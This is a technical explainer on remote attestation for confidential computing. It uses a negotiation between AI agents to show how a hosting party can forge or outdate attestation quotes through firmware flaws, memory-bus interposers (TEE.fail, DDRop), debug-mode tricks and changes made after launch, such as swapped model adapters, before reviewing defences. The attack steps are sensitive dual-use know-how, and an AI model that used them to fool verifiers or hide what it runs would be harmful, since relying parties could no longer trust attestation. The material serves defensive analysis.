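In one demonstration, the attacker switched on debug mode after the VM had passed attestation. One bit in the records determines whether the Secure Processor will decrypt the VM's memory for the host. The page containing that bit is encrypted, so the host cannot write a chosen value, but it can overwrite part of the page with arbitrary ciphertext. This decrypts to something effectively random, so the debug bit has a 50% chance of being on. If it is off, the host tries again. Over 1,006 runs, this took an average of 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds, and the VM could not detect any of it. In the negotiation, A would check that the debug flag is off and send its price, and a moment later B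 could read the price or change anything in the VM.

In the other demonstration, the researchers forged quotes. The Secure Processor calculates a VM's measurement once, at launch, and stores it in the same records. They started an unmodified VM and copied its encrypted measurement, then started a modified VM and pasted the copy over its true measurement. In every trial, when the modified VM requested a quote, the Secure Processor signed the unmodified VM's measurement.

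The attack needs no physical tampering, but the attacker must be able to install a modified BIOS. Some motherboards accept only a BIOS that the manufacturer has signed. This does not protect A if B chose the motherboard, and large cloud companies often design their own.

The researchers tested only a Zen 5 server because they had no suitable motherboard for older chips. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-54510. Its summary mentions "some Zen 5-based products", but it lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which run from Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD released those fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025. A cautious relying party should treat all processors in these series as affected until they have the update.

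### What a quote really reports

A quote would have been accurate in Plundervolt, CacheWarp and StackWarp, because the chip had loaded the published program before the host made the processor run it wrongly. In Fabricked's debug attack, the quote is also accurate when the Secure Processor signs it, but it is out of date milliseconds later. The forged quote is false from the start, although its signature, certificates and chip are genuine. A would find nothing on AMD's revocation list, because nobody had stolen a key.

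A quote reports what is in the Secure Processor's records. The Secure Processor cannot independently check those records against the actual state of the machine. It keeps some of them in main memory and reaches them through a fabric that the host's BIOS helps to configure. It also does not monitor the main cores, so it cannot detect that one of them has returned to the wrong function.

The makers' lists of trusted parts therefore need to be read with some caution. AMD's documents leave the BIOS out of the trusted computing base. But until the fix, a quote could be false if the BIOS failed to lock the routes, so the BIOS was in practice part of that base.

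### Do the patches settle the matter?

The makers fixed all four flaws, and A can check for several of the fixes. AMD's notices on Fabricked and StackWarp give the minimum firmware or microcode version that a safe machine's quote should show, though the StackWarp notice gives none for the 8004 series. A quote also shows whether a VM requires the neighbouring thread to stay idle. Zhang and colleagues expected that option to block StackWarp, but they could not test it because the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support it. If A enforces these conditions, B cannot pass A's checks with an old, vulnerable machine, as long as the version number in the quote is genuine.

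But relying parties get this information late. AMD released the StackWarp microcode in July 2025, disclosed the flaw in January 2026 and added the version numbers to its notice on 27 February. For more than seven months, B could have declined the update while A had no published version number to check against. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud companies have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the fix, even though the cloud company may be the attacker.

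An attacker can also exploit a flaw before a fix exists. AMD received the StackWarp report on 24 March 2025 and released the fix for its newest servers, the EPYC 9005 series, on 30 June. It received the Fabricked report on 3 August and released the fix for the same series on 26 November. For 213 days of that year, people outside AMD knew of at least one of these flaws in its newest servers and no fix was available. During that time, A could have made every possible check and still accepted a worthless quote.

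Zhang and colleagues found StackWarp by an automated search. They flipped the writable control bits of a Zen 4 server, except those known to crash it, and watched for errors in a VM on the neighbouring thread. Only one bit had an exploitable effect, and they found none when they ran the same search on an Intel server with TDX. These results make another flaw of exactly this kind less likely.

Less reassuringly, CacheWarp and StackWarp exploit unrelated parts of the processor, yet they led to the same three results: a stolen RSA key, an SSH login and administrator rights. AMD's fix for CacheWarp closed one route but left the host in control of the hardware it shares with the VM. The stack engine bug that StackWarp exploits is present in the first Zen generation, from 2017, but nobody reported it to AMD until 2025.

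The setup of the ownership table has failed more than once. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, describes a separate flaw, announced by AMD in October 2025, that let an administrator write to the table while SEV-SNP was starting. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, describes another attack through Infinity Fabric, which makes the Secure Processor write values that the attacker controls. Thomas-Krenn's *Security Advisories for AMD-SB-3029* covers a microcode bug, reported internally at AMD and announced in November 2025, that could make VMs use outdated address translations. Including StackWarp and Fabricked, there were at least four announcements of flaws that threatened the integrity of SEV-SNP VMs in about six months.

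Such flaws may be harder to find than this record suggests, since researchers seldom publish searches that fail. The shorter list of known attacks on Intel's TDX is also weak evidence that it is safer than AMD's technology. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine TDX as well, but gave up because Intel's checks on the BIOS are proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published much of its firmware source code, which helped them find the flaw. Google's reviewers found no weakness in how TDX handles a malicious BIOS, but they complained about the missing specifications and source code. TDX has also had a serious flaw in the feature that moves running VMs between machines.

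It seems reasonable for A to assume that a fully updated server still has at least one flaw of this kind, and to ask whether B is likely to know of it. Specialists had to do a good deal of reverse engineering to develop the attacks above. B is unlikely to do that much work for one small sale, but a state might if the stakes were high enough.

A longer job gives B more time to find a flaw it can use. The price comparison takes a fraction of a second, and once the program has erased the prices, a flaw that B learns of next year cannot change the result. An agent that runs for years is exposed to every flaw B discovers in that time. New discoveries can also undermine archived quotes. If B had kept quotes from 2025 to prove what its Zen 5 server was running, they would have become much weaker evidence when AMD announced Fabricked, because B could have forged any that came from the older firmware.

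## What can someone with physical access to the server do?

B needs only control of the host's software for the attacks described so far, and the makers have fixed many of them with updates. But B may also own the server and keep it in its own building. B can then open the case, attach equipment to the memory bus (the wiring between the processor and the memory modules) and take as long as it likes. This is the position of a company that runs its agents on its own machines, or a state with its own data centres.

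*Poster: TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes blockchain networks that already rely on quotes from machines like these and let any computer with a valid quote join, wherever it is. Many applications use TEEs so that users do not have to trust whoever runs the computers. Their designers often acknowledge the poor security record of TEEs, but argue that physical attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment.

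### What server TEEs gave up

Intel first offered SGX on desktop and laptop processors, and this version, client SGX, had strong defences against memory tampering. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) explains that the processor encrypted each block of an enclave's memory, added a tag that would reveal any change, and kept track of the block's version. It had to store the version numbers in ordinary memory too, so it protected them with a second layer of version numbers, that layer with a third, and so on up to a top layer inside the chip. An attacker could put back an old block together with its old version number, but could not reach the top layer, so the check failed. According to *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (2017), the processor then aborted the read.

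These checks take more time and memory as the amount of memory to protect grows. When Lee and colleagues wrote, the enclaves on any one Intel chip could use at most 93.5 megabytes in total. A large language model can need more than a thousand times as much.

For servers, Intel switched to a simpler scheme that stores no version numbers. Chuang and colleagues report that the change let SGX protect 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory in a similar way. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that in all three, the ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the physical address. In client SGX, it also depended on a value that changed with every write.

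Server TEEs lost two protections as a result. Their encryption is deterministic, so someone who reads traffic on the memory bus can tell when a program writes the same value to the same address again. They also have no freshness check that works against a physical attacker, so someone who can interfere with the bus can make the processor accept old data as current.

### Reading a key from repeated ciphertexts

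The table shows how four small numbers might look on the bus when a program writes each one twice to the same address. The ciphertexts are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Value | Server TEE, first write | Server TEE, second write | Client SGX, first write | Client SGX, second write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9F | 9F | 51 | C8 |
| 1 | 3C | 3C | E0 | 17 |
| 2 | D7 | D7 | 2B | 94 |
| 3 | 08 | 08 | 76 | AF |

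A listener cannot decrypt the ciphertext D7, but one who learns that it stands for 2 can recognize every later 2 at that address. This does not work on client SGX, because writing the same value to the same address again produces a different ciphertext.

A dictionary like this is enough to steal a signing key. Intel's and AMD's chips sign quotes with ECDSA, a common signature method. For each signature, the signing program picks a new secret number k and multiplies a point on a curve by it. To save time, it first fills a table with small multiples of the point. It then works through k a few bits at a time and copies out the table entry that matches those bits.

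Suppose the program takes two bits of k at a time, so the table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3. The attacker watches the program fill the table and learns which ciphertext stands for which entry. This dictionary has to match the address where the program later puts its copy, because the same entry encrypts differently at other addresses. If the copies then appear on the bus as D7, 3C and 08, and these stand for entries 2, 1 and 3 (10, 01 and 11 in binary), this part of k is 100111.

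With the whole of k, the attacker can calculate the private key. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + r × d) / k

where h is the hash of the signed message and d is the private key. (The arithmetic is modular, meaning that numbers wrap around at a fixed limit.) The attacker knows everything here except d, and can rearrange the equation:

d = (s × k − h) / r

Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation to obtain an Intel key. Constant-time code does not prevent this, because a recognizable copy of each entry the code selects still crosses the bus.

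A's reserve price has a similar weakness, because the number of plausible prices is limited. Intel describes WireTap, one of the attacks below, as building a dictionary for "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. B could feed the program a series of test prices, record the encrypted form of each one at the address where the program keeps A's price, and compare A's price with those records when it arrives. This would work only while the VM kept the same encryption key and the program reused the same address. The program's author could prevent it by combining each price with a new random number before writing it to memory.

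### The falling cost of physical attacks

The table lists the main attacks on memory. Most of them use an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Equipment | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2020) | About $170,000 to buy, or from $6,500 a month to rent | Client SGX | A record of the addresses an enclave used |
| BadRAM (2024) | Low-cost, no interposer | SEV-SNP | A VM with a back door passed attestation |
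| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, including SGX attestation keys |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX servers with DDR4 memory | The attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR5 memory | Intel's key for certifying attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD VM |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP servers with DDR5 memory | On TDX, access to other VMs' memory and a forged measurement |

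The cost has fallen, but by less than the difference between the first and last rows. The $170,000 was the purchase price of one commercial analyser, and Lee and colleagues also found two that an attacker could rent by the month. Chuang and colleagues consider $170,000 a vast overestimate of what such an attack ever required. The $159 excludes assembly and development.

Membuster extracted data from client SGX without breaking its encryption, by recording the memory addresses that the processor sends over the bus unencrypted. It recovered most of the sensitive data in a spell checker and in Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, from a single uninterrupted run. Host software can learn addresses too, but it usually has to interrupt the program or disturb its cache, and a program can check for that. Membuster caused no interference that the program could detect. The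 defense against both Membuster and a host that traces addresses is to write code whose memory accesses do not depend on the secret.

BadRAM exploits the small chip on each memory module that reports the module's size to the computer. The attacker changes that information so that the module appears larger than it is. The extra addresses then lead to memory that already has an address, which is called aliasing. The processor protects the original address, but the host can reach the same memory through the alias. Kowatek's *AMD's trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* describes how an attacker could copy a good VM's launch measurement and substitute it for that of a VM with a back door. The security company Eclypsium says that two of its researchers had already discussed using the same chip to stop a server from starting, at a conference in 2018.

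The defence against BadRAM is to look for aliases when the machine starts. According to *Rogue Memory*, Intel already did this for TDX and server SGX, and AMD added a similar check. Client SGX resisted the attack almost entirely, because of its integrity and freshness checks.

Battering RAM gets past a startup check by creating the aliases once the machine is running. The module cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. It let the researchers read and write SGX's protected memory at will. They say Intel and AMD left out freshness checks to protect more memory (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

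WireTap reads memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap's builders used second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Both 2025 attacks on DDR4 left open the possibility that newer servers were safe, since DDR5 memory is faster and uses a different command format, but an attack on DDR5 ruled this out about a month later.

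An attack that at first requires physical access can later be adapted to need only software. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* described an attack that uses a script to create aliases on ordinary PCs, which is possible because several manufacturers leave the memory module's information chip open to rewriting. The attack defeated Microsoft's protected enclaves in Windows, which are a different technology from the server TEEs discussed here. A relying party that dismisses an attack because it requires physical access should consider that a later version may not.

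### How TEE.fail took a key from a fully updated server

TEE.fail applied WireTap's method to DDR5 memory. Intel lists its fourth and fifth generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The attack requires control of both the operating system and the hardware, which B has on its own server. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for SGX and TDX, and the equipment could monitor only one of sixteen memory channels. The researchers therefore used the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also used the operating system to pause the enclave at the right moments and push its data out of the cache onto the bus.

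Chuang and colleagues targeted the provisioning certification enclave, which certifies a machine's attestation key. The enclave does this with the provisioning certification key, which Intel has certified. SGX and TDX both depend on this key, and it passes through main memory when the enclave uses it. The researchers extracted one from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which Intel's attestation system gives to machines with all current updates.

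They could then create their own attestation keys, certify them with the stolen key, and sign a quote for any program on any computer, even one without a TEE. In the negotiation, B could run a program that keeps A's reserve price, and use a laptop to sign a quote containing the published program's measurement. The certificates would lead to Intel, the nonce and measurement would match, and the machine would have the best available status. This defeats the assumption that only genuine chips hold certified signing keys.

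Updates and new keys resolved earlier thefts of SGX keys, such as ÆPIC Leak, but an update cannot remove the cause this time. Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine of existing processors, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

AMD's servers were also vulnerable, but less so. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 server, despite ciphertext hiding, but they did not obtain AMD's attestation key. Sakurai notes that Intel's TEEs hold their attestation keys in main memory, whereas AMD's attestation key stays in the Secure Processor. B could therefore use this method on an AMD server to steal the private key that protects its conversation with A, but could not sign quotes for machines that do not exist.

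### The systems TEE.fail broke

The researchers tried TEE.fail on three systems that people were using.

BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars' worth each month. It uses TDX to assure users that the operator of a machine cannot see or exploit their transactions. A dishonest operator with a forged quote could obtain the system's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users (front-running) without detection.

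The second system, Phala Network's dstack, is a toolkit for running packaged programs inside TDX VMs. Chuang and colleagues could defeat its protection for every application that relies on it. They demonstrated this on two applications, one of which was a chat interface for a language model. The chat interface ran with no TEE protection but passed the attestation checks for both TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing, using a GPU quote from another computer for the NVIDIA check. A user who carefully checked the quotes before typing a confidential prompt would not have detected the problem.

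Secret Network runs private smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that keep their data hidden, in enclaves that all share one master key. The researchers could have used a forged quote here too, but they instead read a node's private key directly from Secret's own enclave, which gave them the master key for the whole network. Protecting Intel's attestation enclaves better would not have stopped this, because an application's own keys cross the same bus.

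Secret Network replied that neither data nor funds were at risk and that it had already added mitigations against WireTap. Such measures can make it harder for a new attacker to join, but they would not help if someone had already copied the master key. The Hacker News did report in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research. Sharing a single key across every machine is still a poor choice, because the least secure server then determines the security of all the others. A group of AI agents that share one secret through attested servers would have the same problem.

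### DDRop and the missing freshness check

TEE.fail only reads traffic on the memory bus. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) showed how to interfere with DDR5 memory on a running server. Its interposer makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting the error. The old contents remain, and they decrypt correctly when the processor next reads them because it encrypted them earlier for that same address. CacheWarp had a similar effect on AMD processors, but it dropped the writes inside the chip, where AMD could fix the fault with microcode.

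The harm depends on which write disappears. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues chose writes to a VM's page tables, which only the TDX module may edit and which it encrypts under the VM's key. An attack on a server that B controls goes like this:

1. B starts a confidential VM of its own and arranges for chosen data to be left in a page of memory, encrypted under that VM's key.
2. B's host asks the TDX module to use the page as a new page table for the same VM.
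3. The module writes empty entries to clear the page, and the interposer discards those writes.
4. The leftover data decrypts into page-table entries that B chose, and the processor follows them.

B's VM can now reach any physical address in the machine. The researchers describe this step as fully deterministic, so it does not depend on lucky timing. They then used this access in two ways.

In the first demonstration, the attacker switches on debug mode in somebody else's VM. The processor encrypts the control record containing this setting under the victim's key, so the attacker has to overwrite it blindly, as in Fabricked. Each attempt has a 50% chance of turning the debug bit on. Once it is on, the host can copy the victim's memory in readable form. The host then restores the original ciphertext, and the victim keeps running without detecting the change.

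In the other demonstration, which matters more to A, the attacker's VM edited its own control record. The processor encrypts that record under the VM's own key, so the attacker can write exactly what it wants. The researchers replaced the VM's launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. When the VM requested attestation evidence, the TDX module put the false measurement in a valid report. So B could start a VM that keeps A's price, give it the published program's measurement, and pass A's checks.

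TDX has an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, that makes the processor store a check value with each block of memory. Intel offers it on fifth generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and recommends it against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. It stops a VM from tampering with memory encrypted with another VM's key, which prevents the attack on debug mode. But old data written under the VM's own key still has a valid check value, so an attacker can still forge the measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) likewise reports that the researchers demonstrated the memory-reading and debug-mode attacks only in the default mode.

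The optional mode is therefore useful to a customer who shares a cloud server with strangers. It does little for A, because B starts the VM itself and wants A to mistake it for another program, so B has no need to break into anyone's VM. The mode also doesn't help against TEE.fail, because it leaves the encryption deterministic.

B may be able to forge quotes for longer with DDRop than with a key stolen through TEE.fail. B can use a stolen key to sign quotes anywhere, but only until Intel discovers the theft and revokes the key. DDRop requires the modified server for each forged measurement, but the chip and its keys are genuine and no key has leaked, so Intel may have no reason to revoke anything.

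### AMD's position

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited, and De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestation only for TDX. The likely reason is that the two designs trust different tables. TDX relies on the contents of its encrypted page tables, so an attacker who plants an entry there controls what the VM can reach. On SEV-SNP, the untrusted hypervisor already manages the corresponding tables, and the processor checks each access against a separate ownership table, so planting an entry doesn't let the host do anything new. The ownership table would be a more valuable target. Fabricked corrupted it by making writes disappear, but it did so through the BIOS, and AMD has since fixed that flaw.

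AMD's Secure Processor is also vulnerable to physical attack. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues briefly disturbed the chip's supply voltage while the Secure Processor was starting, which made it accept their code. They could then extract the secrets from which its attestation keys are derived and forge quotes. The attack worked on the first three generations of EPYC servers, so keeping the key off the memory bus protects it from interposers but not from every physical attack.

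### The makers' reply and the researchers' answer

Intel and AMD said of DDRop, as they had of TEE.fail, that attacks requiring physical access fall outside their threat models. Arm said the same about Battering RAM. Intel had stated the limits of its server encryption in 2021 in *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper on extending SGX to servers with several processors. For that reason, it did not issue WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw.

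A has less to check for a physical attack than for a software flaw. After StackWarp and Fabricked, AMD published minimum versions that A could demand in a quote. A has no such version to demand for physical attacks, because software and firmware updates cannot patch the vulnerability, as SecurityWeek reported of Battering RAM. A program can protect some of its secrets by randomizing them before writing them to memory, but The Hacker News says such countermeasures are likely to be expensive. They also don't protect A against a forged measurement, since B's substitute program would not include them.

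A real fix would need a new memory encryption engine that checks freshness across a terabyte of memory without slowing the server too much. Chuang and colleagues say this requires further research, and as of 2026 Sakurai thinks waiting for it is unrealistic.

De Meulemeester and colleagues dispute the makers' argument that physical attacks are out of scope, because confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud company. A DDRop attacker needs one short visit to install the interposer and can do everything else through software. They name three ways the device could get installed: a technician or contractor with access to the racks could do it, somebody could plant it while the server or its memory is in transit, or a government could compel the company to give access. Chuang and colleagues add the case that concerns A most, in which the operator itself is the adversary.

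*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, though that cannot include the work of learning how to do it. TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus, which somebody might notice, but the DDRop board runs at full speed. Its designers have published the designs and firmware, so a competent hardware engineer only has to reproduce the attack. B would probably not bother for a sale worth a few hundred dollars, but the cost of the equipment would be no obstacle in a negotiation worth millions.

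A should therefore give little weight to a quote from a server in B's own building when B would gain much by cheating, even if the server is fully updated. Intel servers offer the least protection, since researchers have both stolen their keys and forged their measurements on current hardware. AMD servers have a better record against interposers, but their memory encryption has the same two gaps, and AMD does not promise that they will withstand such an attack either.

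If B agrees to use a server in a commercial data centre, and A can confirm that the program runs there, B no longer has easy physical access and has to find an accomplice or tamper with a delivery. That is a serious obstacle for an ordinary company, which would also risk exposure. It is easier for a state if the data centre is on its territory, because the state may be able to order the operator to admit its technicians and keep quiet. Two states that wanted to check each other's AI systems this way would have to agree on which country hosts the servers, who delivers them, and who may enter the server room.

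## Does the program that was measured stay the program that runs?

Even if B's server is fully updated and in a building that A trusts, and nobody is probing its memory, the quote can still mislead A. The program can change in the TOCTOU gap between its measurement at launch and the moment A relies on the quote.

The VM's software can load new code or data. The host can weaken the protections around the VM after A has checked the quote. An intruder can also exploit a bug to make the program do things its author never intended, without changing its code.

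### A quote issued ten minutes after launch

Suppose B runs an AI agent in a confidential VM. The VM starts at 10:00, and the chip measures its initial contents. At 10:05 the agent's software downloads an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the language model behaves. At 10:10 A sends a nonce and receives a quote.

Intel's TDX also has runtime measurement registers, where software inside the VM can record what it loads after launch. A TDX quote covers these registers along with the launch measurement (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*). The table shows what a quote would contain at each time. L is the launch measurement, 0 is an empty register, and R is the register's value after the software has recorded the adapter.

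| Time | Event | Launch measurement | Register, if the software records the adapter | Register, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The VM starts | L | 0 | 0 |
| 10:05 | The agent loads the adapter | L | R | 0 |
| 10:10 | A receives a quote | L | R | 0 |

L never changes, because it covers only what the host loaded at launch. It would also stay the same if B gave the agent a new system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A would correctly conclude that B launched the published program but would learn nothing about the adapter.

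Software can add to a runtime register but cannot set it to a value of its choice:

new value = SHA-384(old value, SHA-384(adapter))

As with the launch measurement, each value depends on the one before, so nobody can remove an entry without restarting the VM. B also sends A a list of the files it loaded. A repeats the calculation from this list and checks that the result is R. Confidential VMs can get a similar record from a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in many PCs. Thijsman and colleagues describe this as a recent response to the same problem.

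The weakness is in the table's last column. If the software does not record the adapter, the register does not change. A therefore has to check in the published source that the program hashes every file before using it. An intruder who already controls the VM can skip the hashing for anything loaded later, although the earlier entries remain. A also has to decide whether the adapter is acceptable, and the hash helps with that only if A has examined the file.

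### Why a fresh nonce does not help

The 2021 review *Remote Attestation* describes nonces as the usual countermeasure to TOCTOU attacks. Nonces do stop B from saving a good quote, changing the software and then presenting the old quote.

But a nonce shows only that the signature is recent. *Arca* (2026), which describes a system for running packaged programs in confidential VMs, notes that AMD's quotes combine the nonce with a measurement of the VM's initial memory. The nonce in B's quote shows that the chip signed L at 10:10, but L still describes the VM's memory as it was at 10:00.

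A chip that measured the program again for every request would do better, but an attacker could still get around it. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues, 2020) studied small devices that work this way, such as the sensors in electricity meters. An attacker can reprogram a meter to report false readings and restore the original program just before the daily check. Keeping the schedule secret does not prevent this, since the malware can erase itself when the request arrives.

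They define security against this attack with a game. The relying party picks a starting time t₀ and later requests a measurement at time t₁. The attacker wins if the device passes the check even though, at some time t,

t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁ and memory(t) ≠ expected memory

A scheme is secure if the attacker has only a negligible chance of succeeding. Frequent checks do not achieve this without taking up too much of the device's time. In one example, the malware needs a million processor cycles to infect the device, do its work and disappear, while measuring 4 kilobytes of program takes 3.6 million. To catch the malware every time, the device would have to start each check less than a million cycles after the last one ended, and would spend almost 80% of its time measuring itself.

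Their own system, RATA, instead uses a small circuit to record when the program memory last changed. Software cannot overwrite this record, and the measurement includes it. The circuit made the processor less than 5% larger and added no running time. Checks became faster, because a device whose program has not changed only needs to measure the record, which takes about a tenth of the time needed to measure 4 kilobytes.

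RATA works because these devices keep all their code in one fixed area of memory and cannot run code from anywhere else, whereas a server loads code into many parts of its memory. RATA also ignores changes to data, so a circuit of this kind would have missed the adapter and system prompt in the example, which are both data.

### Locking the disk

B could also give up the ability to change the program by using a read-only verified disk. The publisher divides the disk's contents into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in groups until one root hash remains. The root hash goes into the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers. The kernel checks each block against the root hash when reading it and rejects any altered block.

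The launch measurement then covers every program on the disk, including those the VM has not yet loaded. The adapter would have to be on the disk from the start, and adding it would change L. The VM does extra hashing whenever it reads from the disk, and B has to publish a new image and restart the VM for every update.

Disk verification does not cover files that a program downloads into memory, storage that the VM can write to, or code that a running program generates. *PS-UIE* (2026) finds that existing runtime defenses for confidential VMs protect the kernel but leave ordinary programs exposed. It proposes checking those programs too and producing evidence that a remote party can verify.

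### Debug mode during a migration

The VM's software can stay exactly as A measured it while the host removes the VM's protection. In 2025, Google and Intel found a way for a host to do this in TDX during a five-month joint review of version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* describes the review, and the full results are in Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*.

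The reviewers concentrated on two new features: live migration, which moves a running VM to another machine, and partitioning, which lets a VM contain smaller VMs. Version 1.5 had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, much of it for these features. The reviewers read the code, ran experiments on a real TDX machine and used Google's Gemini model to help look for flaws. They left out the SGX enclave that signs TDX quotes, the software of the host and the VM, and side channels that reveal which memory a VM uses. They also left out the small VM that supervises migrations, because it was not ready.

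The Google-Intel security audit of TDX found five vulnerabilities. Four, with severity scores between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 10, could leak the TDX module's own memory. The fifth, CVE-2025-30513, scored 7.9 and let a host take over a VM completely. SecurityWeek's *Google-Intel Security Audit Reveals Severe TDX Vulnerability Allowing Full Compromise* reports another 35 findings, which it describes as bugs, weaknesses and possible improvements, so not all of them are security flaws. In its advisory, Intel (2026) adds a sixth vulnerability, found by its own staff, that threatens only the service's availability.

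CVE-2025-30513 is a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw in the TDX module. When a VM migrates, the module on the destination machine fills in the VM's settings from an encrypted package. The module checked each setting as it arrived and refused any package that would turn on debug mode. But the host could interrupt the import, and the module's other commands did not account for an unfinished import. The host could therefore use a command meant for creating new VMs to overwrite the debug setting, and the module did not check the setting again when the import resumed.

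Debug mode lets the host read all of a VM's private memory, as in Fabricked's attack on AMD servers. B would need only one server. It could start a migration from that server to itself, never finish it, and keep reading the VM's memory while the VM ran. A migration can happen at any time, so B could wait until A had checked the quote and sent its price. The VM would not detect the migration, because TDX does not notify a VM that it is migrating.

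Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that marks an import as in progress, which blocks the other command. It distributed the fixes between September and December 2025 and disclosed the flaws on 10 February 2026. After the disclosure, it began the process that lets relying parties check whether a machine has the fixes.

A can avoid this risk by refusing VMs that permit migration, since the quote shows whether migration is allowed. Google says it has never enabled live migration for TDX in production. If A accepts a migratable VM, it also has to check the migration policy, because a carelessly written policy could let B move the VM to a machine that still has the flaw.

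According to the review, there is also a delay in what quotes show. If the cloud company updates a processor's microcode while the machine is running, quotes do not show the change until somebody restarts the enclave that signs them. TDX also does not notify a VM when an update or migration changes the platform beneath it, so the VM has no signal to request a new quote. Swidowski and colleagues conclude that customers have to trust the cloud company to keep the platform up to date. They recommend switches that would turn off unused features for the whole machine and appear in the quote.

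### Hijacking a program without changing its code

An attacker can also take control of a program without changing its code. Many programs have bugs that let a malicious input overwrite part of their memory, including the addresses that tell the processor where to continue when a function ends. By choosing these addresses, the attacker can string together fragments of the program's own code to do something new, without changing the code's hash.

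Control-flow attestation measures the path the processor takes through the program. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, divided a program into numbered blocks and updated a hash at the end of each one:

new hash = H(old hash, block number)

C-FLAT hashes the sequence of blocks a program executes, so a run through blocks 1, 2 and 5 produces a different hash from a run through blocks 1, 3 and 6. The relying party computes the hashes of all legitimate paths in advance and rejects any other. C-FLAT hashes loops separately and reports how many times each one ran, because otherwise every possible number of repetitions would need its own precomputed hash.

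C-FLAT was tested on syringe pump software with about 13,000 instructions. It detected an attack that made the pump dispense liquid without a request, and another that changed the dose by changing how many times a loop repeated. Measuring added 1.2 to 4.8 seconds to doses that take an hour, or 0.03% to 0.13%. The percentages are this low because the pump is slow, and they would be much higher on a busy server.

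C-FLAT misses attacks that change data without changing the program's path or the number of times a loop runs. For example, if an attacker makes a program read a private key instead of a public file, the program may send the key over the network along a legitimate path. Large programs also have too many legitimate paths to manage. An AI agent has both problems, because its software is very large and a malicious instruction in a document can change its behaviour without causing an unusual path through the code.

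Newer work on small devices tries to reduce the overhead of such measurements and make them harder to falsify. *RunPBA* (2025) uses security features that standard microcontrollers already have, because earlier systems either slowed the device down or needed custom hardware. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) aims to keep evidence reliable after an attacker has taken over the application, which requires isolating the measuring code and its records from the application.

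### Measuring the inputs

*EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) observes that attacks of this kind begin with an input the user did not expect, so it records everything that enters the protected program. On AMD SEV-SNP, a more privileged part of the same VM receives each input and adds it to a running hash before passing it to the program. A user who knows what the inputs should have been can repeat the calculation, and if the hashes match, the host has not inserted anything. Because the method checks inputs, it also catches attacks that leave the program's execution path unchanged.

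The cost depends on how much the program computes for each input. The table shows the extra running time in some of the tests.

| Task | Platform | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Training AlexNet, an image classifier | AMD SEV-SNP | 0.44% to 4.72% |
| Running AlexNet | AMD SEV-SNP | 0.53% to 2.58% |
| Running LeNet-5, a much smaller classifier | AMD SEV-SNP | 1.15% to 18.30% |
| Training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters | Penglai, a research TEE, in an emulator | 0.47% |

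Hashing takes most of the extra time, at 1.51 milliseconds for each 4-kilobyte page on the AMD server. At that rate, hashing a 100-megabyte adapter would take more than 35 seconds.

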